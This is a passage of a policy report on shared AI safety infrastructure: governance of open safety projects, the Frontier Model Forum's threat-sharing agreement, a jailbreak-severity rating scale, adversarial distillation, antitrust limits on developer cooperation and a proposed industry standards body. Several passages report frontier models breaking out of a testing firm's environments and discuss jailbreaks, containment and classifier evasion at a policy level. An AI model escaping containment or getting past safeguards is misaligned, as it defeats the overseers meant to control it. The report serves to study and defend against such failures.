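| OpenTitan | Root-of-trust design, firmware and tests | Member organisations and academics | Gold members, plus silver members on technical matters | Contributors keep copyright; lowRISC owns the name | Members, in fees and engineers' time | Two of the four board members, or lowRISC's Project Director |
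| Agentic AI Foundation (MCP) | Protocol for connecting models to tools | Paying companies; anyone may propose changes | Board on money, maintainers on the protocol | Open licence, hosted by the Linux Foundation | Member companies | MCP's lead maintainers |
| ROOST | Moderation tools and a community around safety models | Anyone may use the tools; partners fund them | ROOST's own board | Open licences | Companies and philanthropists | ROOST for its tools, OpenAI for its classifier |
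| MLCommons (AILuminate) | Safety benchmark | Companies and researchers | Its working group, under MLCommons | MLCommons, which keeps half the prompts secret | Members and sponsors | MLCommons |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Security guidance | Sponsors; anyone may contribute | Sponsors and a technical committee | Open licences | Sponsors | The technical committee |
| Inspect | Evaluation software | No membership | Nobody | The British government, under an open licence | British taxpayers | The institute's maintainers |

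Only three of these projects contain parts that could be safety-critical. The two roots of trust are the clearest cases, because an attacker who defeats one can load altered software underneath every other safeguard on the machine. Inspect's sandbox becomes safety-critical when someone tests a model that could break out and do damage. Inspect's scoring software is important too, but a wrong score does harm only if somebody relies on it to release a dangerous model. ROOST's classifier would become safety-critical if a company made it the last barrier against dangerous requests, which would be unwise. MCP, AILuminate and the coalition's guidance are useful but not safety-critical.

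### What the developers keep to themselves

None of the seven projects covers the containment systems that frontier developers use for their most capable models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published code that restricts what their coding agents can do on a user's computer, but each company alone decides what goes into its version.

Developers also keep secret the classifiers that screen their own products for dangerous requests, along with most of their in-house tests for abilities such as building biological weapons. Some of this secrecy protects the public, since a leaked classifier would be easier to evade. Companies do share records of attacks and near misses, mostly through the Frontier Model Forum, but no public repository holds them.

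Commercial motives explain much of the pattern. A protocol becomes more valuable to Anthropic when OpenAI uses it too, and a cloud company gains when all its suppliers' chips prove their identity in the same way. But a containment system loses some of its value when rivals have it. Frontier developers therefore have the least commercial reason to share the parts they would gain most from checking together.

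## How do rival developers share threat information and best practice?

Threat information is easier to share than containment software because a company can warn its rivals about an attack without handing over its own defences. The leading AI developers share it through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced in July 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum passes warnings between its members, publishes guidance and funds research.

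### Members, board and money

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, an applicant must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must publicly acknowledge the risks, publish its guidelines for managing them, and have safety reviews that can delay or suspend a release. It must also support outside evaluations, take part in the Forum's work and help fund it for at least three years.

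The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model, for membership purposes, as one that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. If the best of those models scored 60 on a test, a company whose new model scored 61 would qualify, even if more recent models had reached 80. Unlike California's threshold, which is a fixed number of computing operations, this one rises automatically as models improve.

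All six members of the Frontier Model Forum at the end of 2025 were American. They did not include SpaceXAI or any Chinese developer, so the Forum had no agreed way to warn some of the companies whose models an attacker might try next.

Each voting member of the Frontier Model Forum appoints one director, according to a copy of the Forum's tax return on the website Siviq. All voting members belong to the same class, so none can buy extra influence as a strategic member can at OpenHW. Universities and civil society groups have no seat on the board. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) names the six directors, at least four of whom work in policy or public affairs. Their backgrounds suit a body that writes guidance, but if the Forum ever maintained containment software, it would need a committee of engineers with real authority, as OpenTitan has.

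The Forum's membership fees came to $2 million in the year to June 2024 and about $3 million in the next. It had four paying members for most of the first year and six in the second, which suggests a fee of about $500,000 each. That is roughly four times what OpenHW charges its largest members, but it pays for little engineering. The Forum spent about $1 million in its first year, a fifth of it on lawyers. Some of the legal cost came from setting up, but competitors who meet regularly will always need legal advice because competition law limits what they may tell one another.

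The founding members and several philanthropic donors also created the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million pot for research that has awarded about $9.2 million to 23 recipients in two rounds. Through it, rival developers have helped pay for a shared evaluation tool in one of the most dangerous fields, the Virology Capabilities Test. The research group SecureBio built the test, a set of 322 questions on solving practical problems in virus research, and safety teams, regulators and academics can use it. The fund's independent manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over, so companies now manage money for research into the risks of their own products.

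### How a best-practice document comes about

The Forum organises its guidance into four workstreams: AI and biology, AI and cyberattacks, the security of AI systems, and frontier AI frameworks. A frontier AI framework is a company's policy on what it will do when a model becomes dangerous. For biology, the Forum regularly brought together experts from inside and outside the member companies to discuss threats, tests and safeguards, and drew on their discussions in its publications.

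The Frontier Model Forum publishes issue briefs and longer technical reports, which go into more detail about how to carry out a policy. One brief, *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, draws on published research and on safety experts across the Forum. The Forum's *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports up to the end of July 2026.

A March 2025 brief addresses the problem of secrecy by sorting the results of biological safety tests into those a company should publish, those it should show only to trusted experts, and those it should keep private. A shared repository could use the same three tiers for its files.

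The Frontier Model Forum describes some of its conclusions as "emerging industry consensus". *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) uses the phrase for the level of hacking ability at which a model needs closer attention. The wording may carry legal weight, because California's act refers to practices the industry agrees on. The six companies know more about frontier models than most outsiders, but they also have an interest in thresholds that their next product won't cross. The phrase also doesn't show how much any company conceded to reach agreement.

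Shared guidance has not made the companies equally safe. In July 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reported running the same attacks on four frontier models. The testers found hundreds of reliable ways past the safeguards of the two weakest models and none for the two strongest. The gap separated some Forum members from each other, as well as members from non-members. It might have been wider without the guidance, but companies that read the same documents evidently put very different amounts of effort into applying them.

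### The 2025 information-sharing agreement

In March 2025, 20 months after announcing the Forum, the members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about dangers unique to frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page gives three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended behaviour. They include jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and poisoned training data.
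- Threats are attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission. Members can share who is behind an attempt, how it works and what technical traces it leaves.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking, or operating without human control.

Warnings about dangerous capabilities are probably the hardest to share. A developer that warns competitors its unreleased model has become much better at hacking also reveals how far ahead it is, whereas a jailbreak warning reveals a weakness the developer wants to fix anyway.

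The list also doesn't clearly cover faults in how models are tested. When models broke out of Irregular's test environments in 2026, the set-up of the tests was at least partly to blame. A badly isolated test network isn't obviously a flaw in a model, a threat to it or a capability, so a member could reasonably think the agreement didn't cover it. The Forum published a brief on information sharing and incident reporting in May 2026, which suggests that it sees more work to do on incidents.

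The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 is the main public account of what members exchanged. It mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and says that these helped companies strengthen their models. The Forum also used the shared material to write guidance on requests that could serve either defenders or attackers, and to build datasets for testing how models handle them.

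That is encouraging, but the update is the Forum's account of its own work, and it gives no counts or named cases. Outsiders can't tell how many reports the members exchanged, whether one company sent most of them, or how long warnings took to arrive. The Forum could publish the number of reports, the typical delay and the share that led to a repair without helping attackers. Even with six members, yearly totals would be unlikely to expose a sender.

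The Forum plans to test sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and to build further channels that include governments. Its founding mandate covered governments, but the 2025 agreement included only member companies.

### Why model copying is different

Developers have a much stronger commercial reason to cooperate against adversarial distillation. Distillation means training one model on another model's answers, and many companies legitimately do this with their own models. In adversarial distillation, someone does it to a competitor's model without permission, often by sending huge numbers of prompts through accounts that look like those of ordinary customers. The Forum published a brief called *Adversarial Distillation* on 23 February 2026.

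Sharing information could help developers detect copying because a copier can spread its requests over several companies. Each developer might see a few thousand unremarkable accounts, but if three developers compared records and found the same payment details or prompt patterns, they would recognize a single campaign. Copying seems to count as a threat under the 2025 agreement if the copier uses false accounts to get access.

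The companies also have a safety reason to stop distillation, because a copy may have the original model's abilities without its safeguards. But they would want to stop it even if it were harmless, since a cheap imitation takes their customers. Successful cooperation on distillation would therefore be weak evidence that they will also report their own embarrassing mistakes. Cooperation would raise harder legal questions if the companies went from comparing evidence to jointly refusing a customer.

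### Rating a jailbreak

Members who exchange jailbreaks need to know which to repair first. The Forum has therefore drafted a common scale, described in the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. Version 1.0 covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and is open for public comment until 21 December 2026. The assessor gives four scores from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the ends of each scale:

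| Score | What 0 means | What 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | A skilled person must steer the model | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
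| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. The assessor adds severity and likelihood together and converts the total to a rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts most because it sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest.

Take an invented jailbreak that makes a model clearly better than public tools at one family of attacks, though not as good as it would be without safeguards. It works on several targets of the same kind. An attacker needs some experience to use it, and finding it took a specialist team a few weeks. Reasonable scores might be:

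- capability gain 2, capability scope 1, so severity is 3
- ease of deployment 2, ease of discovery 1, so likelihood is 3

The total is 6 out of 12. If someone posts the technique on a public forum, the ease of discovery score rises to 3 and the total to 8, although the model hasn't changed. A developer that receives a report therefore needs to keep checking whether the technique has leaked.

By contrast, a jailbreak that everybody knows, that anyone can use and that works for every kind of attack, but that only produces what a free tool already offers, scores 0, 3, 3 and 3, a total of 9. Simple addition would rank it above the more dangerous jailbreak, so the framework needs a ceiling. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak with a score of 0 can still be harmful, and that ordinary security measures and the platform's own rules should deal with it.

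### The moving baseline

Capability gain depends on what attackers can already do, so the same jailbreak can score lower every year. Anthropic illustrated this in July 2026 with Log4Shell, a serious flaw, disclosed in December 2021, in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell at that time would have been severe, because no other tool could find it. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would score zero.

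Anthropic's example came with its own draft scale, which closely resembles the Forum's. It also adds up four scores, and scoring stops if the capability gain is zero. But Anthropic treats the sum as a minimum that assessors may raise but never lower. They might raise it if a narrow, unreliable jailbreak had revealed one critical flaw in widely used software. The sum would understate the severity of such a case, since a narrow technique gets few points for scope however bad the result.

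A moving baseline makes sense for deciding what to repair, because a developer gains little by blocking something that attackers can get elsewhere. It works less well as a measure of danger. Suppose five developers guard a hacking ability well and a sixth releases a model that offers it to anyone. Jailbreaks that unlock the same ability in the other five models would then have a capability gain of zero, so their ratings would improve even though the world had become less safe. The release would also give the other five developers an excuse to guard the ability less carefully.

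Ratings will be hard to compare over time unless each one records its date and the tools that the assessor used as the baseline. They may also differ between assessors, because a developer would like a low rating for a flaw in its own model and the person who found the flaw would like a high one. The Forum intends to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and it should do so before anyone relies on the scale.

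The US government shut off access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch because of an alleged narrow jailbreak, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. The government used export controls to impose the suspension, which was brief, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*. An agreed scale for jailbreak severity might have helped officials judge whether a narrow jailbreak justified the suspension.

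### How other industries do it

American banks have shared warnings since 1999 through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC). Such centres, known as ISACs, grew out of a 1998 presidential directive that asked operators of critical infrastructure to pool what they knew about attacks. Health care, aviation, car making and other industries now have their own.

ISACs usually let the sender decide who may see a report. They use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels common throughout cybersecurity:

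| Label | Who may see the report |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the people who receive it directly |
| Amber, strict | Staff of the receiving organisation who need to know |
| Amber | The same staff, and clients who need to know |
| Green | The wider security community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

AI developers could label the exact text of a jailbreak red and a general description green. The difference between the two amber labels would matter a great deal to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, because their cloud customers include other AI companies. The labels aren't legally binding, so a sender who wants more than voluntary compliance also needs a contract.

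FS-ISAC also lets members report anonymously, and its staff pass on the warning without the name. This works with thousands of member firms, but six AI developers could often guess the sender. The host could hold reports for a month and release them in batches, but developers need to hear about a jailbreak that is spreading online within hours. Admitting more companies would hide the sender better but add places where a report could leak. AI developers probably can't have ISAC-style anonymity for their most urgent reports, so they need rules on what recipients may do with a report if they guess who sent it.

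FS-ISAC charges larger firms more, which lets small banks join. If the Forum does charge all its members the same $500,000, the fee is trivial for Google but would keep out a young company with a powerful model. Public funding can be withdrawn. The ISAC for American state and local governments relied on federal money until the government stopped paying at the end of September 2025, and the centre then had to turn to membership fees.

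### The proposal for a dedicated AI body

Gekker and colleagues want industry and governments to build dedicated, trusted systems for exchanging threat intelligence, incident reports and security lessons. Their experts ranked this second in importance among priorities for AI security, behind a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI. They ranked it sixth for cost-effectiveness. The two ranks suggest that the experts expect such systems to be worth having but not cheap.

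Irregular's commercial interests matter less here than elsewhere in the agenda, because information sharing isn't among the recommendations it lists as possible sources of business.

The agenda goes further than the Forum's agreement in three ways:

1. It would connect AI developers with other industries and with government.
2. It covers attacks that use AI, such as AI-assisted attacks on power companies, as well as attacks on AI systems.
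3. Alongside it, governments would give developers classified intelligence about hostile states, and everyone would prepare joint plans for responding to an incident.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) under the Department of Homeland Security.

The Forum could take on this role, since it already has a signed agreement, secure channels and member companies that are used to sharing confidential information. If a second body also collected reports, a warning sent to one might not reach the people who need it. But smaller developers and foreign governments may hesitate to send their secrets to an association that six American companies control. Testing firms should also take part. The testing firm Irregular worked for four developers that had the same problem, so it was better placed than any of them to notice the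 pattern.

A two-layer arrangement would probably work best. The frontier developers would share the exact details of jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities within a small, closed group. A wider centre with independent staff would receive incident reports, remove identifying details and warn everyone else.

### The incentive to stay silent

Voluntary sharing has a good record of lasting. Banks have kept paying for FS-ISAC for more than 25 years, which they would be unlikely to do if its warnings were useless. But it's impossible to tell from membership alone how much information they hold back.

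In AI, the break-ins during Irregular's tests are the most troubling evidence. All four developers whose models broke out had signed the Forum's agreement, but it was not enough to stop one weakness from affecting them all. This doesn't prove that anyone withheld a warning, because a company can't report a break-in it hasn't noticed.

A company that notices an incident might still not report it. Suppose a company that reports loses 3 units through lawyers' time, embarrassment and the risk of a leak, and the warning is worth 1 unit to each of the other five members. The group gains 5 − 3 = 2 from each report, so everyone would be better off if all members always reported. But each company loses 3 by reporting and receives the others' warnings whether it reports or not.

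Members usually can't tell who is failing to contribute, because a company that hides an incident looks exactly like one that had none. This makes it hard to shut out those who don't contribute, which is how groups often solve this kind of problem. If the group required a minimum number of reports, members would meet it with trivial ones. Even a body with the power to punish companies for withholding reports, as the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might have, would first have to detect the withholding.

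The Fable 5 episode, in which a government cut off a developer's product over one narrow jailbreak, gives other companies reason to hesitate before describing their own jailbreaks, even in confidence. It also gives the members a common interest, because officials who lose patience with one developer may impose rules on all of them.

Outside researchers can make it harder for developers to keep quiet about flaws. Anthropic invites researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 through a reporting programme, but AI Frontiers argues that outside researchers generally lack effective ways to report flaws. Someone who finds a technique that works on four companies' models may have to report it to each one separately, under different rules. A single address that forwarded each report to every affected developer would spare researchers the repeated work, and no developer could then claim that it hadn't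 been told.

Employees are another possible source of threat information. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and removes the names before anyone else sees the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. A similar system for AI developers would let an engineer report a containment failure to an independent host without first asking the company's lawyers, so the company would gain much less by staying silent.

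## What does competition law allow?

A company may stay silent about an incident on its lawyers' advice, because competition law makes many conversations between rivals risky. Competition law, called antitrust law in the US, is based on the idea that customers get better products at lower prices when companies compete for them. Rivals escape that pressure if they agree on what to sell, when to sell it or how much to charge. But rivals can also cooperate in ways that help customers, such as by agreeing on the shape of a plug, so the law has to allow some cooperation and forbid the rest.

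### How American law sorts agreements

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws agreements "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, that would cover most contracts, so courts prohibit only unreasonable restraints. They treat agreements to fix prices, divide customers or limit output as unlawful *per se*, meaning companies can't defend them by pointing to good effects. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

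Safety is a fairly weak defence for an agreement that restricts competition. In the 1970s, the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978, because a defendant can't justify a restraint by claiming that competition is harmful. AI developers who say that competition forces them to cut corners on safety are making much the same argument.

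Section 1 applies only if there is an agreement, so a company that slows down by itself doesn't violate it, even if it hopes its rivals will follow. The Justice Department can prosecute *per se* violations as crimes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys-general and private plaintiffs can bring civil cases. A private plaintiff who wins normally receives three times its losses, and a sympathetic government can't stop a private suit.

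### The European equivalent

In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. It exempts those that improve production or technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary and leave real competition in place. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines explain how it applies these tests to cooperation between competitors. A technical standard is generally safe if anyone affected can help to write it, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary and everyone can use the standard on fair terms. A companion regulation automatically exempts joint research by competitors with a combined market share of up to 25%, which the frontier developers together would probably exceed. EU law doesn't excuse a cartel because it serves a good cause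 either. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a combined €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. AI developers that agreed on how much safety is enough could face a similar charge.

### The existing shelters

In a 2014 statement, the Justice Department and the FTC distinguished cyber-threat data from commercial plans and said that properly designed sharing of threat data was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq notes that the statement doesn't necessarily settle questions about the pace of AI development or the timing of releases. The statement also describes only how the agencies use their own discretion, though a judge in a private case might find it persuasive.

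The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives stronger protection because it is a statute. Companies may exchange a "cyber threat indicator or defensive measure" for cybersecurity purposes without violating antitrust law. An attempt to steal model weights fits this description well, while a jailbreak is a less clear case. A warning that a new model is good at virus research probably doesn't fit, since it doesn't concern a threat to a computer system.

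The act may not last, so a shared attack database would have to be lawful without it. It was due to expire in September 2025 and has lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Congress has extended it only until 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House had passed a defence bill that would renew it through 2035, but the Senate hadn't begun debating its own version. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long renewal to include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

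The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 helps joint research ventures and standards bodies. Courts must judge their covered activities under the rule of reason, and those that notify the government can limit damages to the plaintiff's actual losses. If customers lost $100 million, the venture would owe them $100 million instead of $300 million. The act has three limits that matter here:

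- It protects companies that make or carry out a contract, so informal cooperation may not qualify.
- The limit on damages covers a standards body itself, but not the companies that take part in it.
- It excludes agreements that restrict the sale of members' products, and most exchanges of information about prices, costs or sales.

Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business-review letter before they start. The department may reply that it doesn't intend to sue, that it would sue, or that it won't commit itself. Even a favourable letter states only the department's current intention. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a November 2025 paper by the lawyer Nicholas Felstead, suggests that AI developers may have avoided this route because a refusal to commit would leave them more exposed.

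| Shelter | Effect on government cases | Effect on private suits | Would it cover an agreed delay of releases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 statement | Agencies are unlikely to object to threat-sharing | None, though it may persuade a judge | No |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | Exempts threat-sharing | Exempts threat-sharing | No |
| Research and Production Act | Rule of reason applies | Rule of reason applies, and damages can be limited | No |
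| Business-review letter | Justice Department states its intention | None | Only if the department approved it |

Until December 2024 there was a fifth shelter, guidelines on cooperation between competitors that the two agencies issued in 2000. One of the guidelines' "safety zones" covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. If only five frontier developers had such efforts, at most two of them could have worked together under this zone. The guidelines would therefore have done little for a body that all five joined, as Felstead acknowledges, but companies could at least learn from them how the agencies reasoned.

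### Is the law really in the way?

Felstead thinks that most safety cooperation, including joint testing and incident reports, would probably survive a legal challenge. But fear of a case can still deter companies, so he favours new guidelines and an exemption modelled on the cybersecurity act. The Law Reform Institute has drafted such an exemption for information and assistance relating to "frontier model risk", under which the agencies could still go to court to stop anticompetitive conduct. Felstead would also amend the research act to permit pauses in development if they were transparent, time-limited and open to review.

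The argument became a public dispute in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that developers in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits to development. One possibility was a checkpoint. For example, a model that could exploit software flaws at a certain rate would have to pass further safety tests before its developer continued. He asked the government for a narrow waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations".

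The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, objected within days, saying that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies would use it to keep newcomers out. He was giving his personal opinion, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. His concern fits his August remarks, in which he cited near-weekly releases by the big developers as evidence of healthy competition (Broadband Breakfast, *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*, 2026). An agreement to slow down would remove that evidence.

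Some smaller companies agree with Ferguson. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, said a small group of commercially aligned companies shouldn't write the rules behind a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

Other officials argue that an exemption is unnecessary. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, also considers existing law sufficient. Stanley Woodward, who was overseeing the antitrust division in September, offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. OpenAI doesn't fully share Anthropic's view either, and its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver for the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google.

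Much of this disagreement comes from people discussing different conduct. Kanter is describing shared warnings and joint security work, while Amodei also wants limits on development. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a narrower July bill by Senators Banks and Schiff that would exempt only the sharing of threat information.

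Almost immediately after the officials' reassurances, on 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs rely largely on the other companies' leaders' public endorsements of Amodei's essay the day it came out. These seem weak evidence of an agreement. Still, the suit supports the developers' claim that private plaintiffs are a threat whatever the agencies think. It doesn't show that developers need an exemption to share code or warnings, because the plaintiffs object only to a joint slowdown and accept that each company may slow down alone.

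In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the independent antitrust specialists who answered the Chamber's question opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that agencies could weigh safety against lost competition, given the engineers' case.

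That guidance has been slow to arrive. *The “Safety” Cartel* (aicentral) reports that the agencies asked for public comments on new guidelines in February 2026 and closed the consultation in May. In September, Woodward said that the Justice Department was considering guidance on AI safety, but the specialists were still asking for it two months later. The department published a memo on AI on 3 December, but on a different subject. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) says it covers how companies should use AI and comply with existing law.

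The specialists' position looks right for shared infrastructure. Most of what members would build together is probably already lawful, and a business-review letter on a specific charter would settle more than a general exemption that Congress might take years to pass.

### Five proposals, from safest to riskiest

1. **Shared containment code.** Members write software together and publish it for anyone to use. They save money and needn't discuss prices or plans, and they could register the project under the research act. The danger would be a promise not to build anything better. In 1969 the American government sued the big carmakers over a joint programme on pollution controls, alleging that they had agreed to hold the technology back. The carmakers settled.

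2. **A common attack database.** The 2014 statement fits this closely. The risk lies in the details around a report, which might reveal what an unreleased model can do or when it will launch. An independent host doesn't remove that risk. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a July ruling that revived a suit against Atlantic City casino-hotels, which had allegedly supplied private price and occupancy data to the same software company, knowing that their rivals did too. A different appeals court, whose territory includes California, had rejected a similar claim in 2025. Attack records are much less sensitive than room prices, but members should still strip out anything commercial.

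3. **A common pre-release test.** Rivals may agree on how to measure a danger if each decides for itself what to do about the result. The main risk is that members design or interpret the test to hurt a competitor. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), officials of a standards committee who had ties to a maker of boiler safety devices arranged an official letter suggesting that a rival's device was unsafe. The Supreme Court held the society itself liable. A shared AI test would need to protect small developers and makers of open models from the same treatment.

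4. **A joint refusal to use a supplier.** Suppose that five developers agreed to drop a testing firm after its systems let models escape. Lawyers call this a group boycott. Courts condemn some boycotts *per se*, especially when the companies together control something that the target needs to compete, and weigh others under the rule of reason. A firm that tests frontier models has few other customers, so it could go out of business and would have every reason to sue. The developers could instead share the technical facts about the fault and let each company decide separately. The same goes for a customer whom several developers suspect of copying their models.

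5. **An agreed delay of releases.** This looks like an agreement to limit output, the kind that courts usually condemn without hearing excuses. The risk depends on who makes the decision. Felstead goes through four versions of a scheme for pausing when a model fails a danger test. A company that pauses by itself runs little risk, and a contract to pause together is very risky. If all the developers hired the same auditor and promised to stop whenever it failed anyone's model, they could argue for the rule of reason, but one company's failure would still halt another's work. A pause that the law requires doesn't violate antitrust law at all. Felstead also notes that OpenAI's charter promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that is close to building human-level AI. Stopping alone would be lawful, but working out the assistance with the rival could create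 an illegal agreement.

The wording of an agreement can change where it falls on this list. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* contrasts a promise to slow down collectively with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The law firm expects a court to view these very differently. However, careful wording wouldn't help if the members' emails showed that they had actually agreed on dates.

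### What a charter can do

Mondaq recommends that companies define a project narrowly, limit sensitive exchanges, keep their decisions independent and check whether the project shuts anyone out. A charter for shared AI infrastructure could turn that advice into specific rules:

- **Scope.** The charter lists the components that members may work on. It bars discussion of prices, customers, computing budgets, training plans and release dates.
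- **Meetings.** Members circulate an agenda in advance, as OpenHW's committees must, keep minutes and have a competition lawyer present who can stop the discussion.
- **People.** Members send engineers instead of sales or product staff. Independent employees of the body receive raw reports and remove commercial details before passing them on.
- **Access.** Any company that meets published technical criteria can join, and outsiders can use the tests and code on fair terms. A company that the body turns away can appeal to someone who doesn't work for a competitor.
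- **Conflicts of interest.** Nobody rules on a competitor's product. The Hydrolevel case shows why the body itself needs this rule, since it can be liable for what its volunteers do.
- **Freedom to differ.** Members may use other components, build better ones and exceed any common standard. Each decides alone whether to buy, sell or release something.

Members should also notify the government under the research act, and they could ask for a business-review letter on the charter before signing it. Both steps would cost little compared with a lawsuit.

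The rule that members remain free to differ probably offers the most legal protection, but it is also the most awkward for safety. A developer could release a model the day after it failed the common test, and the other members couldn't lawfully have agreed to prevent the release.

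## Can members enforce rules on one another?

A body would need authority from a source other than its members' promises to punish a developer for ignoring a failed test. Stockbrokers, nuclear operators and chemical companies have all tried to police themselves. The brokers and nuclear operators have done it best, and in both industries a public regulator with real powers backs the industry's own body.

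### What is known about the Standards Authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices US brokers. He expected industry to provide most of the funding because the body would need top engineers and a lot of computing power. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google.

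Most of the other details come from unnamed people. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) cites "people familiar with the matter" as saying the three companies want to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Stan (2026) gives the body's tentative name in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* and notes that her outlet hadn't independently verified the report.

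The reported plan, as Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* relays it, gives the authority four jobs:

- support outside organisations that test models before release
- write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents
- define what the developers' existing voluntary promises mean in practice
- set qualifications for independent auditors

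None of these jobs involves punishing anyone. Stan notes that the enforcement powers remain unspecified, which is the most important gap in the plan. The working group is also debating whether the authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some of the group think the center lacks the resources to test thoroughly.

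Nobody has settled who will have to join. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the same report, says the first round probably won't include Meta or many developers of open models. They could come under the standards later if their models reached a threshold set by the authority itself, which would mean three companies deciding which of their competitors' products need testing.

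The founders originally wanted federal oversight. The White House had drafted an executive order, but 李 reports that it stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed new regulation. The White House then told the three companies to reach consensus within the industry first. The founders still seem to hope for official support, since they considered a former AI adviser to President Trump and a former science adviser to President Biden for chief executive. Some people on their list hadn't heard from them.

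By early December 2026, the companies had not announced a launch and no major news outlet had reported one. The founders' timetable runs into 2027, so the authority isn't late yet.

### What makes FINRA work

American securities law requires brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to a registered securities association, and FINRA is the only one that accepts them all. A firm that FINRA expels generally has to stop dealing with the public.

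FINRA's examiners inspect its member firms, and its disciplinary panels can fine or expel them or suspend their staff. In 2021 FINRA ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, most of it as a fine and the rest to customers. This was the largest penalty FINRA had imposed up to then.

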